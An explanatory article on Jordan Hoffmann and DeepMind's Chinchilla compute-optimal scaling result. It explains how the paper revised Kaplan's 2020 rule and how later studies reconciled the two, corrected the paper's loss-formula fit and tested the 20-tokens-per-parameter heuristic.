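# Jordan Hoffmann and the Chinchilla Scaling Result

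## Who is Jordan Hoffmann, and what problem did his paper address?

In March 2022 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, found that as the computing budget for training a language model grows, the model's size and the amount of training text should grow in about equal proportion. Most large models of the time were therefore too big for their computing budgets, and a smaller model trained on more text could outperform them on the same budget.

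Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reported the Chinchilla result in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It is named after the model the team built as a test. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size of Gopher, DeepMind's previous large model, but took about the same amount of computing to train and did better on nearly every task the team tried.

Jordan Hoffmann is that paper's first author. He joined DeepMind as a research scientist in 2020, after a PhD, according to the news digest OODA Loop's *Microsoft AI gets a new London hub*. He later left for Inflection AI, a start-up that the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2022. In early 2024 Suleyman and much of Inflection's staff, including Hoffmann, moved to Microsoft to run a new consumer division, Microsoft AI. That April Microsoft (2024) announced that Hoffmann would lead the division's new London hub, which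 was to work on language models and supporting infrastructure and tools. His current role is unconfirmed. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a large model from the same division, is signed collectively by the team, so it does not show whether he still holds that position.

"Hoffmann's result" is shorthand for the result of a paper with 22 authors. The paper lists four of them as equal contributors: Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud, Arthur Mensch and Laurent Sifre. It doesn't specify which of the four had which idea.

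The dblp bibliography page *Jordan Hoffmann* lists his papers up to 2023, all of them technical. The early ones deal with machine learning on graphs and crystal structures, and from late 2021 they turn to large language models. The list shows that the same four people also co-wrote the Gopher paper, so when they wrote that current models were too large for their compute budgets, they were correcting their own recent work. In the same paper, they also corrected a study all four had co-written on scaling in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. The Chinchilla paper notes that this study had held the number of training tokens fixed and may therefore have underestimated the benefit of the design.

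Hoffmann has no known public talk or interview about scaling, AI risk, timelines or governance. The closest is an April 2022 DeepMind blog post, *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, which he published with Borgeaud, Mensch and Sifre and which covers only the technical finding.

### What a training budget buys

A language model takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. It contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training makes small changes to them to improve the predictions. Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, written N.

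The training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 2020 dataset behind the rule discussed below held about 16 billion words, or about 23 billion tokens, which is 1.4 tokens per word. D is the number of tokens a model processes during training.

Loss, written L, measures how badly the model predicts. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its error on that token is −ln p, and the loss is the average of these errors. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8. A loss of 2 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Lower is better, but loss can't reach zero on ordinary text because nobody could predict every next word.

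Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in FLOPs (floating-point operations). There is a simple estimate for it, and Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), a group mostly at OpenAI, derive it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, a model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes about 2N operations. Training then needs a second pass, backwards through the model, to work out how to adjust each parameter, and that pass costs about twice as much as the first. So each token costs about 6N operations, and the whole run costs

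C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The estimate applies to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. It leaves out some smaller computations, such as part of relating each token to the ones before it, but it is good enough for planning. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10²³ operations. Hoffmann's team used 5.76 × 10²³ as Gopher's compute budget. A machine that sustained a million billion operations per second would take more than eighteen years to perform the larger number.

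Now suppose the budget is fixed. This is the normal situation, since a laboratory usually knows how many chips it has and for how long, and can afford to train its largest model only once. If C is fixed, then so is the product N × D, and doubling the model halves the text it can read. By the 6ND estimate, the money that paid for Gopher could have bought a model of 140 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, or one of 70 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens. (Chinchilla got 1.4 trillion because the real budget was somewhat above the estimate.)

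With a fixed compute budget, a very small model can train on an enormous amount of text but lacks the capacity to learn the patterns in it, while a very large model uses up the budget when it has barely begun to learn. The compute-optimal split between model size and training data lies between these extremes, where the loss is lowest. Hoffmann and colleagues framed the problem as finding the model size N and number of training tokens D that minimise the loss L(N, D) when training uses exactly C units of compute.

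A laboratory wants to know how the answer changes as budgets grow, because it can search for the best split at small budgets, where training runs are cheap, and then extrapolate. The usual assumption is that the best size and the best amount of data both follow power laws:

N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b.

Since N × D must grow in proportion to C, the two scaling exponents must add up to 1. The 2020 rule and the 2022 paper differ only in how they split that total between N and D.

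### The rule of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. These parameter counts exclude the embedding tables, which turn tokens and their positions into numbers. They found that loss fell along smooth power laws. When model size was the only limit, doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. When compute was split optimally between model size and training data, ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%.

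They also found that a model's shape hardly mattered. Two models with the same number of parameters, one deep and narrow and the other shallow and wide, performed within a few percent of each other. If shape mattered a great deal, the budget problem would be intractable, because there would be no single number N to trade against D.

Their advice was based on the finding that large models were more sample-efficient, meaning that they reached a given loss after fewer tokens than small models did. On this evidence, it was better to train a much larger model and stop well before it had finished learning than to take the obvious approach of training a model until it stopped improving.

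Their exponents were a = 0.73 and b = 0.27, so with ten times the compute, the model should become about 5.4 times larger and the data about 1.9 times larger. (Hoffmann and colleagues quote the rule as 5.5 and 1.8, and most later accounts follow them.) With a thousand times the compute, the model would be about 155 times larger but the text only six or seven times larger, whereas equal growth would multiply each by about 32.

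The exponent 0.27 is the sum of two others. A model reads its tokens in batches and adjusts its parameters once after each batch, so the total number of tokens is the batch size times the number of adjustments, or steps. In the 2020 experiments, the best batch size grew as C^0.24 and the best number of steps as C^0.03, so tenfold compute meant batches about 1.7 times larger and only 7% more steps. Many chips can share the work on one batch, but the steps have to happen one after another. So besides requiring little extra data, the rule had the practical attraction that a laboratory could use far more compute on a model with very little increase in the number of sequential steps.

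The same paper contains another relation between model size and data that is easy to confuse with the compute-optimal rule. To keep a model from overfitting (learning quirks of its training text at the expense of general patterns), the dataset had to grow as N^0.74, so a model eight times larger needed about five times the data. The compute-optimal rule instead concerns how much text to process during training to make the best use of a given amount of compute. Because training stops early under this rule, a model eight times larger processes only a little over twice the tokens.

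This advice was a reaction to common practice in 2020. Kaplan and colleagues remark that researchers typically trained models that were too small, for longer than was efficient, because their hardware could not hold larger ones.

### The models of 2020 to 2022

The field soon grew. The table lists the large dense models that Hoffmann and colleagues compared, with Chinchilla in the last row. The sizes and token counts are theirs, and the last two columns are calculated from those figures.

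| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
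| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG were all trained on about 300 billion tokens, though Megatron-Turing NLG has three times as many parameters as GPT-3. Almost all the extra compute went into parameters, which left Megatron-Turing NLG with only half a token of training text per parameter.

The Chinchilla paper attributes this trend to both Kaplan's 2020 rule and the example of GPT-3, whose training setup others copied. The example seems to have mattered a good deal. Megatron-Turing NLG had about 2.7 times GPT-3's compute, so scaling up from GPT-3 with the 2020 exponents would have given it roughly 365 billion parameters and 390 billion tokens. Its builders chose 530 billion parameters and slightly less text than GPT-3 had. Gopher was closer to the rule, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, compared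 with a recommended 250 billion and 340 billion or so. This is only a rough check because it assumes that GPT-3 itself was on the optimal line, but the rule did call for data to grow slowly, and neither model was trained on more text than GPT-3.

Applying the rule to these models also required a good deal of extrapolation. The largest model in the 2020 experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. Over that range, a modest error in an exponent becomes a large error in the recommended size, and checking for one meant training a second model at full cost. DeepMind ran such a check by training Chinchilla.

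An oversized model is also more expensive to run after training. Producing a token takes about 2N operations for a model with N parameters, so Gopher uses about four times as much computation per token as Chinchilla.

Google's PaLM, another model of this kind, appeared just after the paper. It had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 768 billion tokens, using what DeepMind estimated was about five times Chinchilla's compute. It beat Chinchilla on a range of tasks. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote in their blog post that their formula predicted this, because a large enough compute budget can make up for a poor split between parameters and tokens. They added that the same compute would have been better used to train a model of 140 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. That was ten times the amount of text used to train GPT-3 or Gopher, but it looked modest by 2026, when Microsoft AI trained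 MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens in its main training phase alone.

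## How did the paper conclude that model size and data should grow together?

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models, ranging from about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then used the models' losses to estimate the exponents a and b in three ways. Two of the estimates came from different sets of runs, and the third came from the final losses of both sets combined.

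The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, started high in these runs and fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. The team found that a model ends with the lowest loss when this decline finishes at about the same time as training does. If the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run, the final loss was noticeably worse. A snapshot from the middle of a long run therefore has a higher loss than a shorter run with its own schedule could reach, so the team had to train separate models for each length of training.

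Chance differences between runs were small. Five models of 1.1 billion parameters, each trained on a different random sample of the data, ended with losses that varied by only about 0.1%.

### Following the training curves

For the first estimate, the team trained models ranging from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, with four runs at each size. The longest run at each size processed 16 times as many tokens as the shortest. Each run produced a curve of loss against the compute used so far. At any given amount of compute, the run with the lowest loss had the best available split between model size and training tokens.

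At each of 1,500 levels of compute, the team found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and token count. On logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent, so they fitted one line to the model sizes and another to the token counts. Both slopes were 0.50. All the lowest-loss points lay in the last 15% of a run, as one would expect if models do best when the learning rate has nearly finished falling. Extending the lines to Gopher's compute budget gave a model of 67 billion parameters and about 1.5 trillion tokens.

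### Fixing the budget

For a more direct second estimate, the team chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. At each budget, they trained models of many sizes, giving each model as many tokens as the budget allowed. At the largest budget, a model with 1 billion parameters could train on 500 billion tokens, while one with 16 billion could train on only about 31 billion. The team called the resulting curves IsoFLOP profiles because every model on a curve used the same number of FLOPs.

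At each compute budget, the final loss was lowest at an intermediate model size. The team fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget, using the logarithm of model size, and took its lowest point as the best size. At 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the best size was roughly 5 billion parameters. A line through the nine lowest points gave a = 0.49 and b = 0.51, and a best size of 63 billion parameters for Gopher's budget. This method yields fewer data points than the training curves do, but Hoffmann and colleagues point out that each one comes from a fully trained model.

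They repeated the procedure on two other datasets, using four budgets for each. On C4, a public collection of web text, the exponents were 0.50 and 0.50. On computer code from GitHub, they were 0.53 and 0.47. This is evidence that near-equal growth wasn't specific to DeepMind's text collection, although both datasets are also part of that collection.

A real valley is only approximately a parabola. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the method's results in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, because laboratories including Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft have since adopted it. They generated noise-free data from the Chinchilla paper's loss formula and fitted parabolas to it. When the sampled sizes were centred on the true optimum, the method recovered the exponent exactly but misplaced the best size by a small constant factor at every budget. A constant factor moves the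 line up or down without changing its slope, so the approximation affects the recommended size more than the conclusion about equal growth. Errors can be larger when the sampling drifts off-centre.

### Fitting a formula for the loss

For the third estimate, the team fitted one formula to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The first extra loss shrinks as N grows and the second as D grows, at rates set by α and β.

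The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The calculations below use the more precise exponents α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in comments in the Chinchilla paper's source files and reported in *Chinchilla Scaling*.

The best split follows from some short algebra. With compute fixed at C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), so the loss depends on N alone:

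L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.

At the lowest point the slope of this curve is zero. Differentiating with respect to N, setting the result to zero and multiplying by N gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The left side measures how much the loss falls for a small percentage increase in parameters, and the right side does the same for data. Increasing either by one percent takes one percent more compute. If the two sides differ, shifting compute to whichever of parameters or data reduces the loss more will lower the loss without increasing total compute.

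Gopher was far from this balance. By the formula, its limited size added about 0.05 to its loss and its limited data added about 0.22. A one percent increase in data would have reduced its loss about 3.5 times as much as a one percent increase in parameters. Chinchilla used about the same compute, but its limited size added about 0.09 and its limited data about 0.14, which is a smaller total.

Replacing D with C/(6N) in the balance condition and solving for N gives

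N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

So a = β/(α+β), and since the exponents add up to 1, b = α/(α+β). The fitted values give a = 0.46 and b = 0.54. The parameter exponent α appears in the numerator for data because a large α means that the loss from limited size shrinks quickly as models grow, which leaves more of the budget for data. Equal growth requires α = β, and the fitted values are close enough to give nearly equal growth. For this formula to produce Kaplan's a of 0.73, β would have to be 2.7 times α.

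| Method | a | b | Best size for Gopher's budget | Tokens for a 1-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion | 21.2 trillion |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 63 billion | 26.5 trillion |
| Loss formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion | 94.1 trillion |

All three estimates of a are well below 0.73. To gauge the uncertainty, the team re-estimated the exponents on random subsets of the data. The middle 80% of the results for a ranged from 0.488 to 0.502 with the training curves and from 0.462 to 0.534 with the fixed budgets.

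The methods agree less closely than their exponents suggest, though. Under the loss formula, the best model for Gopher's compute budget is much smaller than under the other methods, and a trillion-parameter model needs about four times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap to the best model size growing slightly more slowly at high budgets, which the fit weighted more heavily. Besiroglu and colleagues later traced it to an error in the fitting procedure.

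### Twenty tokens per parameter

Many people know the Chinchilla result as the rule of thumb that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Readers took this from the paper's list of projections based on the training curves, though the paper doesn't state it as a rule. The list pairs 400 million parameters with 8 billion tokens, 10 billion parameters with 205 billion tokens, and 1 trillion parameters with 21.2 trillion tokens, so the ratio stays between about 20 and 21.

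Equal exponents mean that the ratio of tokens to parameters is constant, but they don't determine its value. They would be equally consistent with 5 or 100 tokens per parameter, and the value of 20 depends on where the fitted lines lie. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this value holds only when the goal is the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget. That goal doesn't include the cost of running the model afterwards.

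Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper didn't match the model designs listed beside them. A standard formula gave counts that differed by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. They refitted the loss formula with three different versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time.

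The rule makes planning very simple. If D = 20N, then

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N².

For Gopher's compute budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, N² is 4.8 × 10²¹, so N is about 69 billion parameters and D is about 1.4 trillion tokens. These almost exactly match Chinchilla's figures.

Now suppose a laboratory has 100 times as much compute. If model size and data grow equally, each becomes 10 times larger, giving about 690 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens. With Kaplan's exponents and the same starting point, the model would grow about 29-fold and the data only 3.5-fold, giving 2 trillion parameters and fewer than 5 trillion tokens, or about 2.4 tokens per parameter. Each further increase in compute would widen the gap between the two plans.

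### Chinchilla against Gopher

The team first ran a small test with a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs, for which Kaplan's rule gave a model size of 4.68 billion parameters and the training-curve method gave 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, with the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

This was a clean comparison, but its compute budget lay inside the range they had already used for the fits, so they needed a much larger run to test the extrapolation. They estimated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. They chose 70 billion, partly because a smaller model would have needed even more text. Chinchilla has 80 layers, the same number as Gopher, but each is half as wide. They trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with Gopher's 300 billion.

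Chinchilla clearly outscored Gopher on the two broadest tests. MMLU is a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, on which random guessing scores 25%. Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, the same in two and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. Its average also exceeded the 63.4% that forecasters had predicted for the best model in June 2023, which was still more than a year away. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of language and reasoning problems, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4% and was worse on only four.

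Chinchilla's gain over Gopher varied by test. On RACE-h, a reading comprehension test from school exams, Chinchilla scored 82.3% and Gopher 71.6%. On some common-sense tests they scored nearly the same, with Chinchilla at 80.8% and Gopher at 79.2% on HellaSwag, and both at 81.8% on PIQA. Chinchilla also matched or beat Megatron-Turing NLG, a far larger model that used more compute, on most of the tests they shared.

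Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than size and data, however. Hoffmann and colleagues list the other changes:

- They used a newer optimiser, AdamW in place of Adam. The optimiser is the procedure that turns measured errors into parameter adjustments.
- They kept a higher-precision copy of the parameters during training.
- They slightly changed the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. About 94% of its vocabulary stayed the same.
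- They drew on the same text collection in different proportions, with more from books and less from web pages.

When the team compared the two set-ups on a model of 680 million parameters, Chinchilla's optimiser and precision changes clearly improved the results. Some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher must therefore come from better training technique. Nobody has measured how much at full scale, since that would have meant retraining Gopher. But technique is unlikely to explain the whole lead, because the small test at 10²¹ FLOPs held these settings equal and found an effect in the same direction.

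Another possible confound is leakage, where test material appears in the training data. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include test material. The team was particularly concerned about this in tests that measure how well a model predicts existing documents. One such test uses the Pile, a large public text collection, and Chinchilla beat Gopher on every part of it. The team put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench, where they thought leakage was less of a problem.

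Even without confounds, comparing Chinchilla with Gopher would not have established the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter and Gopher on about 1. The comparison is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget, but it can't show whether 20 is better than 10 or 40. The team had only these two comparable large runs, with none at intermediate scales, and never trained the 40-billion-parameter model that the loss formula recommended.

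The distance of the extrapolation also matters. Gopher's budget was about 190 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets, and a trillion-parameter model on the paper's list would need more than 200 times Gopher's. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), DeepMind never released the raw results of the fixed-budget runs, so later researchers have worked from 245 points recovered from a published chart. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used such data to fit the loss formula to low-budget runs and tried to predict the losses of runs with up to 50 times more compute. The predictions worsened as the gap in compute widened. Choosing a good split between model size and data is easier than predicting the exact loss, but both assume that the same curves keep their shape at larger budgets.

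The paper's own results suggest that the best model size and amount of data may not grow at the same rate. When the team fitted separate lines to the low, middle and high thirds of their training-curve data, the best model size grew more slowly at higher budgets. They left this bend out of their projections. If it continues, the best models for very large budgets are smaller than the paper estimated and need more text.

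## Why did Kaplan's rule differ, and has the Chinchilla result held up?

Kaplan's team and Hoffmann's trained similar models on similar kinds of text, but Kaplan's team got an exponent of 0.73 for model size and Hoffmann's got 0.50. Hoffmann's team attributed the difference to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's team used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model, and relied on losses from partway through, before the learning rate had fallen far. Hoffmann's team argued that this method understated what a model can learn from fewer than 130 billion tokens, and so contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

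Hoffmann and his colleagues also cited model size as a reason for the difference. Most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million, and small models can show a different trend from large ones.

Hoffmann and his colleagues showed in experiments that a badly matched learning-rate schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best split between model size and data. If the penalty is similar for every model size, the best size doesn't change. Two studies in 2024 tested whether the schedule explained the difference from Kaplan's rule and found other causes.

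### Where Kaplan's higher exponent came from

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the suspected causes one at a time. They used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They trained on OpenWebText2, which resembles Kaplan's dataset, and RefinedWeb, which resembles the web pages that made up about half of DeepMind's.

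They were aiming for 0.88, the value Kaplan's team had measured. The familiar 0.73 is adjusted for batches that were too large for the small models. The table shows how the exponent a fell. Each row keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row drops the learning-rate decay.

| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Counting the final layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
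| Shorter warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuned optimiser settings, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The largest drop came from counting the final layer, which turns a model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team had excluded the embedding tables from their parameter counts. Looking up an entry in such a table takes almost no compute, but their models also used the same table as the final layer, which requires a full multiplication. Leaving out that layer misses about 10% of the compute for the larger models in the reproduction and about 90% for the smallest. Small models therefore appeared to have fewer parameters and use less compute than they did, which made the best model size appear to grow faster with compute.

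Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises gradually to its peak. Kaplan's team gave every model the same warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. Many small models would ideally have finished training by then or soon after. At low budgets, the best choice was therefore a smaller model trained on extra tokens to get past the warmup. At higher budgets, the number of tokens needed to grow only a little, so most of the extra compute went into model size. Porian's team instead set the warmup length in tokens equal to the model's number of parameters.

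They then tested Hoffmann's explanation by giving each run a learning rate that finished decaying when training ended. This lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. Decay lowers the loss considerably but hardly changes which model size is best.

The rest of the gap closed when they tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one of the optimiser's smoothing settings separately for each model size. Kaplan's batches were fixed at about half a million tokens, so a small model trained for its best length took only a few hundred steps. After this tuning, the RefinedWeb exponent was 0.497 with a constant learning rate, and extending the line to Chinchilla's compute budget gave a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

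As a check, the team kept the tuned settings but undid the corrections to the final layer and warmup. The exponent rose to 0.72, close to Kaplan's adjusted 0.73. So the miscounted layer and the long warmup account for nearly all the difference between the two published rules.

These experiments were small. Their largest fixed budget was less than a hundredth of DeepMind's largest. The team had also tuned its settings on models trained for 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured that ratio, but it estimated from the tuning runs that the effect was minor.

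Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar diagnosis mostly by algebra. If a model's depth and width grow together, its non-embedding parameters grow as the cube of the width, while its embedding table grows only in proportion to the width. From the list of models in the Chinchilla paper they estimated

total parameters ≈ N + 47,491 × N^(1/3),

where N here counts only non-embedding parameters. A model with 10 million of these has about 20 million parameters in total, but one with 1 billion has only 1.05 billion. A hundredfold increase on Kaplan's count is thus only about a 52-fold increase in full size.

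Pearce and Song put this relation into the Chinchilla loss formula and calculated the best model size for each amount of non-embedding compute. The result is a curve, so no single exponent describes it. With Epoch AI's corrected version of the formula, described below, the curve's slope is about 0.85 near 10 million non-embedding parameters and 0.54 near 1 billion. They then simulated 20 models across Kaplan's range of sizes and fitted a straight line, as Kaplan's team had done. The line's slope was 0.74 with DeepMind's original values for the formula and 0.78 with Epoch's.

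They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters in total. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. In a separate comparison, moving from Kaplan's type of schedule to DeepMind's raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, the opposite of what Hoffmann's explanation predicts.

Porian and colleagues agree with Pearce and Song on the main cause. Porian's correction adds the final layer, and Pearce and Song's adds the table of token embeddings. The two have the same dimensions, so the corrections add nearly the same number of parameters. Both studies also find that the learning rate needs tuning and that matched decay isn't essential. They differ on warmup, which Pearce and Song didn't identify as a cause. Porian and colleagues note that this difference is why Pearce and Song's simulation gives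 a value near 0.73 rather than the raw 0.88.

Neither explanation makes the 2020 rule correct for large models. Pearce and Song's relation implies that embeddings make up less than 0.2% of the parameters at GPT-3's size, so whether they are counted makes almost no difference. Kaplan's line described small models reasonably well under his team's way of counting parameters, but it went wrong when others extended it a hundredfold.

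### The error in the third method

The Chinchilla paper's own methods also gave different answers, since its loss formula gave a much smaller model for Gopher's budget than the other two methods did. Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, tried to reproduce the formula's fit. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they read values from the vector file of a chart in the paper. Each run is a dot on the chart, with its position showing the model size and compute and its colour showing the loss. They recovered 245 runs this way. For the main fit they dropped five with unusually high losses, all with less than 0.4 tokens per parameter.

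This kind of recovery is imprecise because the chart's vertical axis has no tick marks and its colour scale has only 256 shades, which limits the accuracy of each loss to about 0.01. The exact values of the new fit are therefore somewhat uncertain.

The original paper's narrow confidence interval was a sign of trouble that didn't depend on fine detail in the chart. DeepMind reported an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent a, while Epoch's was about 0.05 wide, or 50 times as wide. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so matching DeepMind's interval would take 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000, and DeepMind probably used fewer than 500.

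The published formula also fitted the recovered data badly, mostly because of rounding. The paper prints the data exponent β as 0.28, while the value in its source files is 0.2849. This small difference matters because the formula raises a very large number to this power. For 100 billion tokens, rounding makes the term for limited data about 13% too large.

The unrounded values still fitted worse than Epoch's because DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too soon. The program adjusted the formula's values step by step to reduce the error across all runs, and was set to stop when further steps brought too little improvement. DeepMind had averaged the errors instead of summing them. With more than 400 runs, this made each improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped before it reached the best fit. It also stopped too soon when the team refitted random subsets of the data to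 estimate the uncertainty. The values hardly moved from their starting points, so the intervals came out far too narrow. Borgeaud, one of the paper's four equal contributors, publicly confirmed the mistake.

| | Original fit, unrounded | Epoch's fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| a = β/(α+β) | 0.46 | 0.51 |

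At Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, the original fit gives a best model size of about 40 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, or 59 per parameter. Epoch's fit gives about 72 billion parameters and about 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 per parameter. Both sizes come from N = G × (C/6)^a, where N is the number of parameters, C is the budget, and C/6 is 9.6 × 10²². G is 1.30 in the original fit and 0.12 in Epoch's, which also has a slightly larger a. With the rounded exponents that the paper prints, the original fit would give 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens.

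The corrected third method agrees with the other two, which gave 67 billion and 63 billion parameters, and with the model DeepMind built. The correction also lowers the paper's strangest projection, the amount of training text for a trillion-parameter model, from 94 trillion tokens to about 16 trillion. The other methods gave 21 trillion and 27 trillion.

Following the faulty fit would have raised the loss only slightly at this scale. By Epoch's formula, the 40-billion-parameter model would have a loss about 0.003 above the lowest possible on this budget, compared with about 0.019 for a model of Gopher's size. Loss changes little near the optimum, which also makes the optimum hard to locate. At 10²⁶ FLOPs, Epoch's fit is consistent with an optimum anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

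### Tests of the formula and of equal growth

The rule that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion could be right even if the additive loss formula is wrong. DeepMind also found nearly equal growth with its training-curve and fixed-budget methods, which don't use the formula, so a better formula wouldn't by itself overturn the rule. That would take evidence that the best ratio of data to parameters changes as compute increases.

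Schaeffer and colleagues found that the ambiguity in the paper's parameter counts made little difference. They then distorted the counts on purpose and refitted the formula to see what kind of error could have produced a false impression of a steady ratio. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio but kept it steady, and random noise mainly widened the uncertainty. Adding a constant to every count distorted the fit more, because a constant matters much more for a small model than for a large one. When they added or subtracted up to about 40 million parameters (the smallest model has 42 million), the fitted α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. If β stays near Epoch's value, the exponent a ranges from roughly 0.65 to 0.43. The higher values of a come from subtracting parameters, which is much like what Kaplan's team did when it left out the embeddings.

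This finding makes it unlikely that a simple counting error in the Chinchilla paper produced its main result. It isn't independent evidence that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, though, because Schaeffer's team trained no new models.

New runs can also be uninformative if they all follow the rule they are supposed to test. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) studied sets of runs that all have the same number of tokens per parameter. If D is always 20N, the formula's size term and data term both become powers of N, with nearly the same exponent. Many different combinations of A and B then fit the runs equally well but give different predictions for models with any other ratio. A laboratory that trains every model at 20 tokens per parameter therefore can't use those runs to find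 out whether 20 is the best ratio.

The proof covers only a single ratio of tokens to parameters. In their main experiments, the team trained models of 5 million to 77 million parameters and compared a narrow fan of 12 ratios, from 1 to 5 tokens per parameter, with a grid that varied size and data independently. Fits to the grid predicted unseen runs better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons and cut the typical error from 0.237 to 0.156. In one pair of fits to Wikipedia text, the fan implied a = 0.36 and the grid a = 0.68, though the grid's fit is also suspect because it put the irreducible loss at zero. Small experiments can therefore misestimate a badly in either direction. When the team reanalysed public collections of larger runs, wider coverage gave no overall advantage at equal numbers of runs. This criticism doesn't apply to DeepMind's own runs, which ranged from 0.04 to 341 tokens per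 parameter and passed the study's test for adequate coverage, which 13 of 24 published designs failed.

A more direct challenge to the formula came from Meta in August 2026. In an additive formula, doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model is small or large. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on Farseer, a public set of 404 runs with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. They estimated the slopes of the loss surface directly from neighbouring runs, without assuming a formula. Larger models gained more from extra data than the additive form allows. To represent this, they added one exponent, k:

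L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

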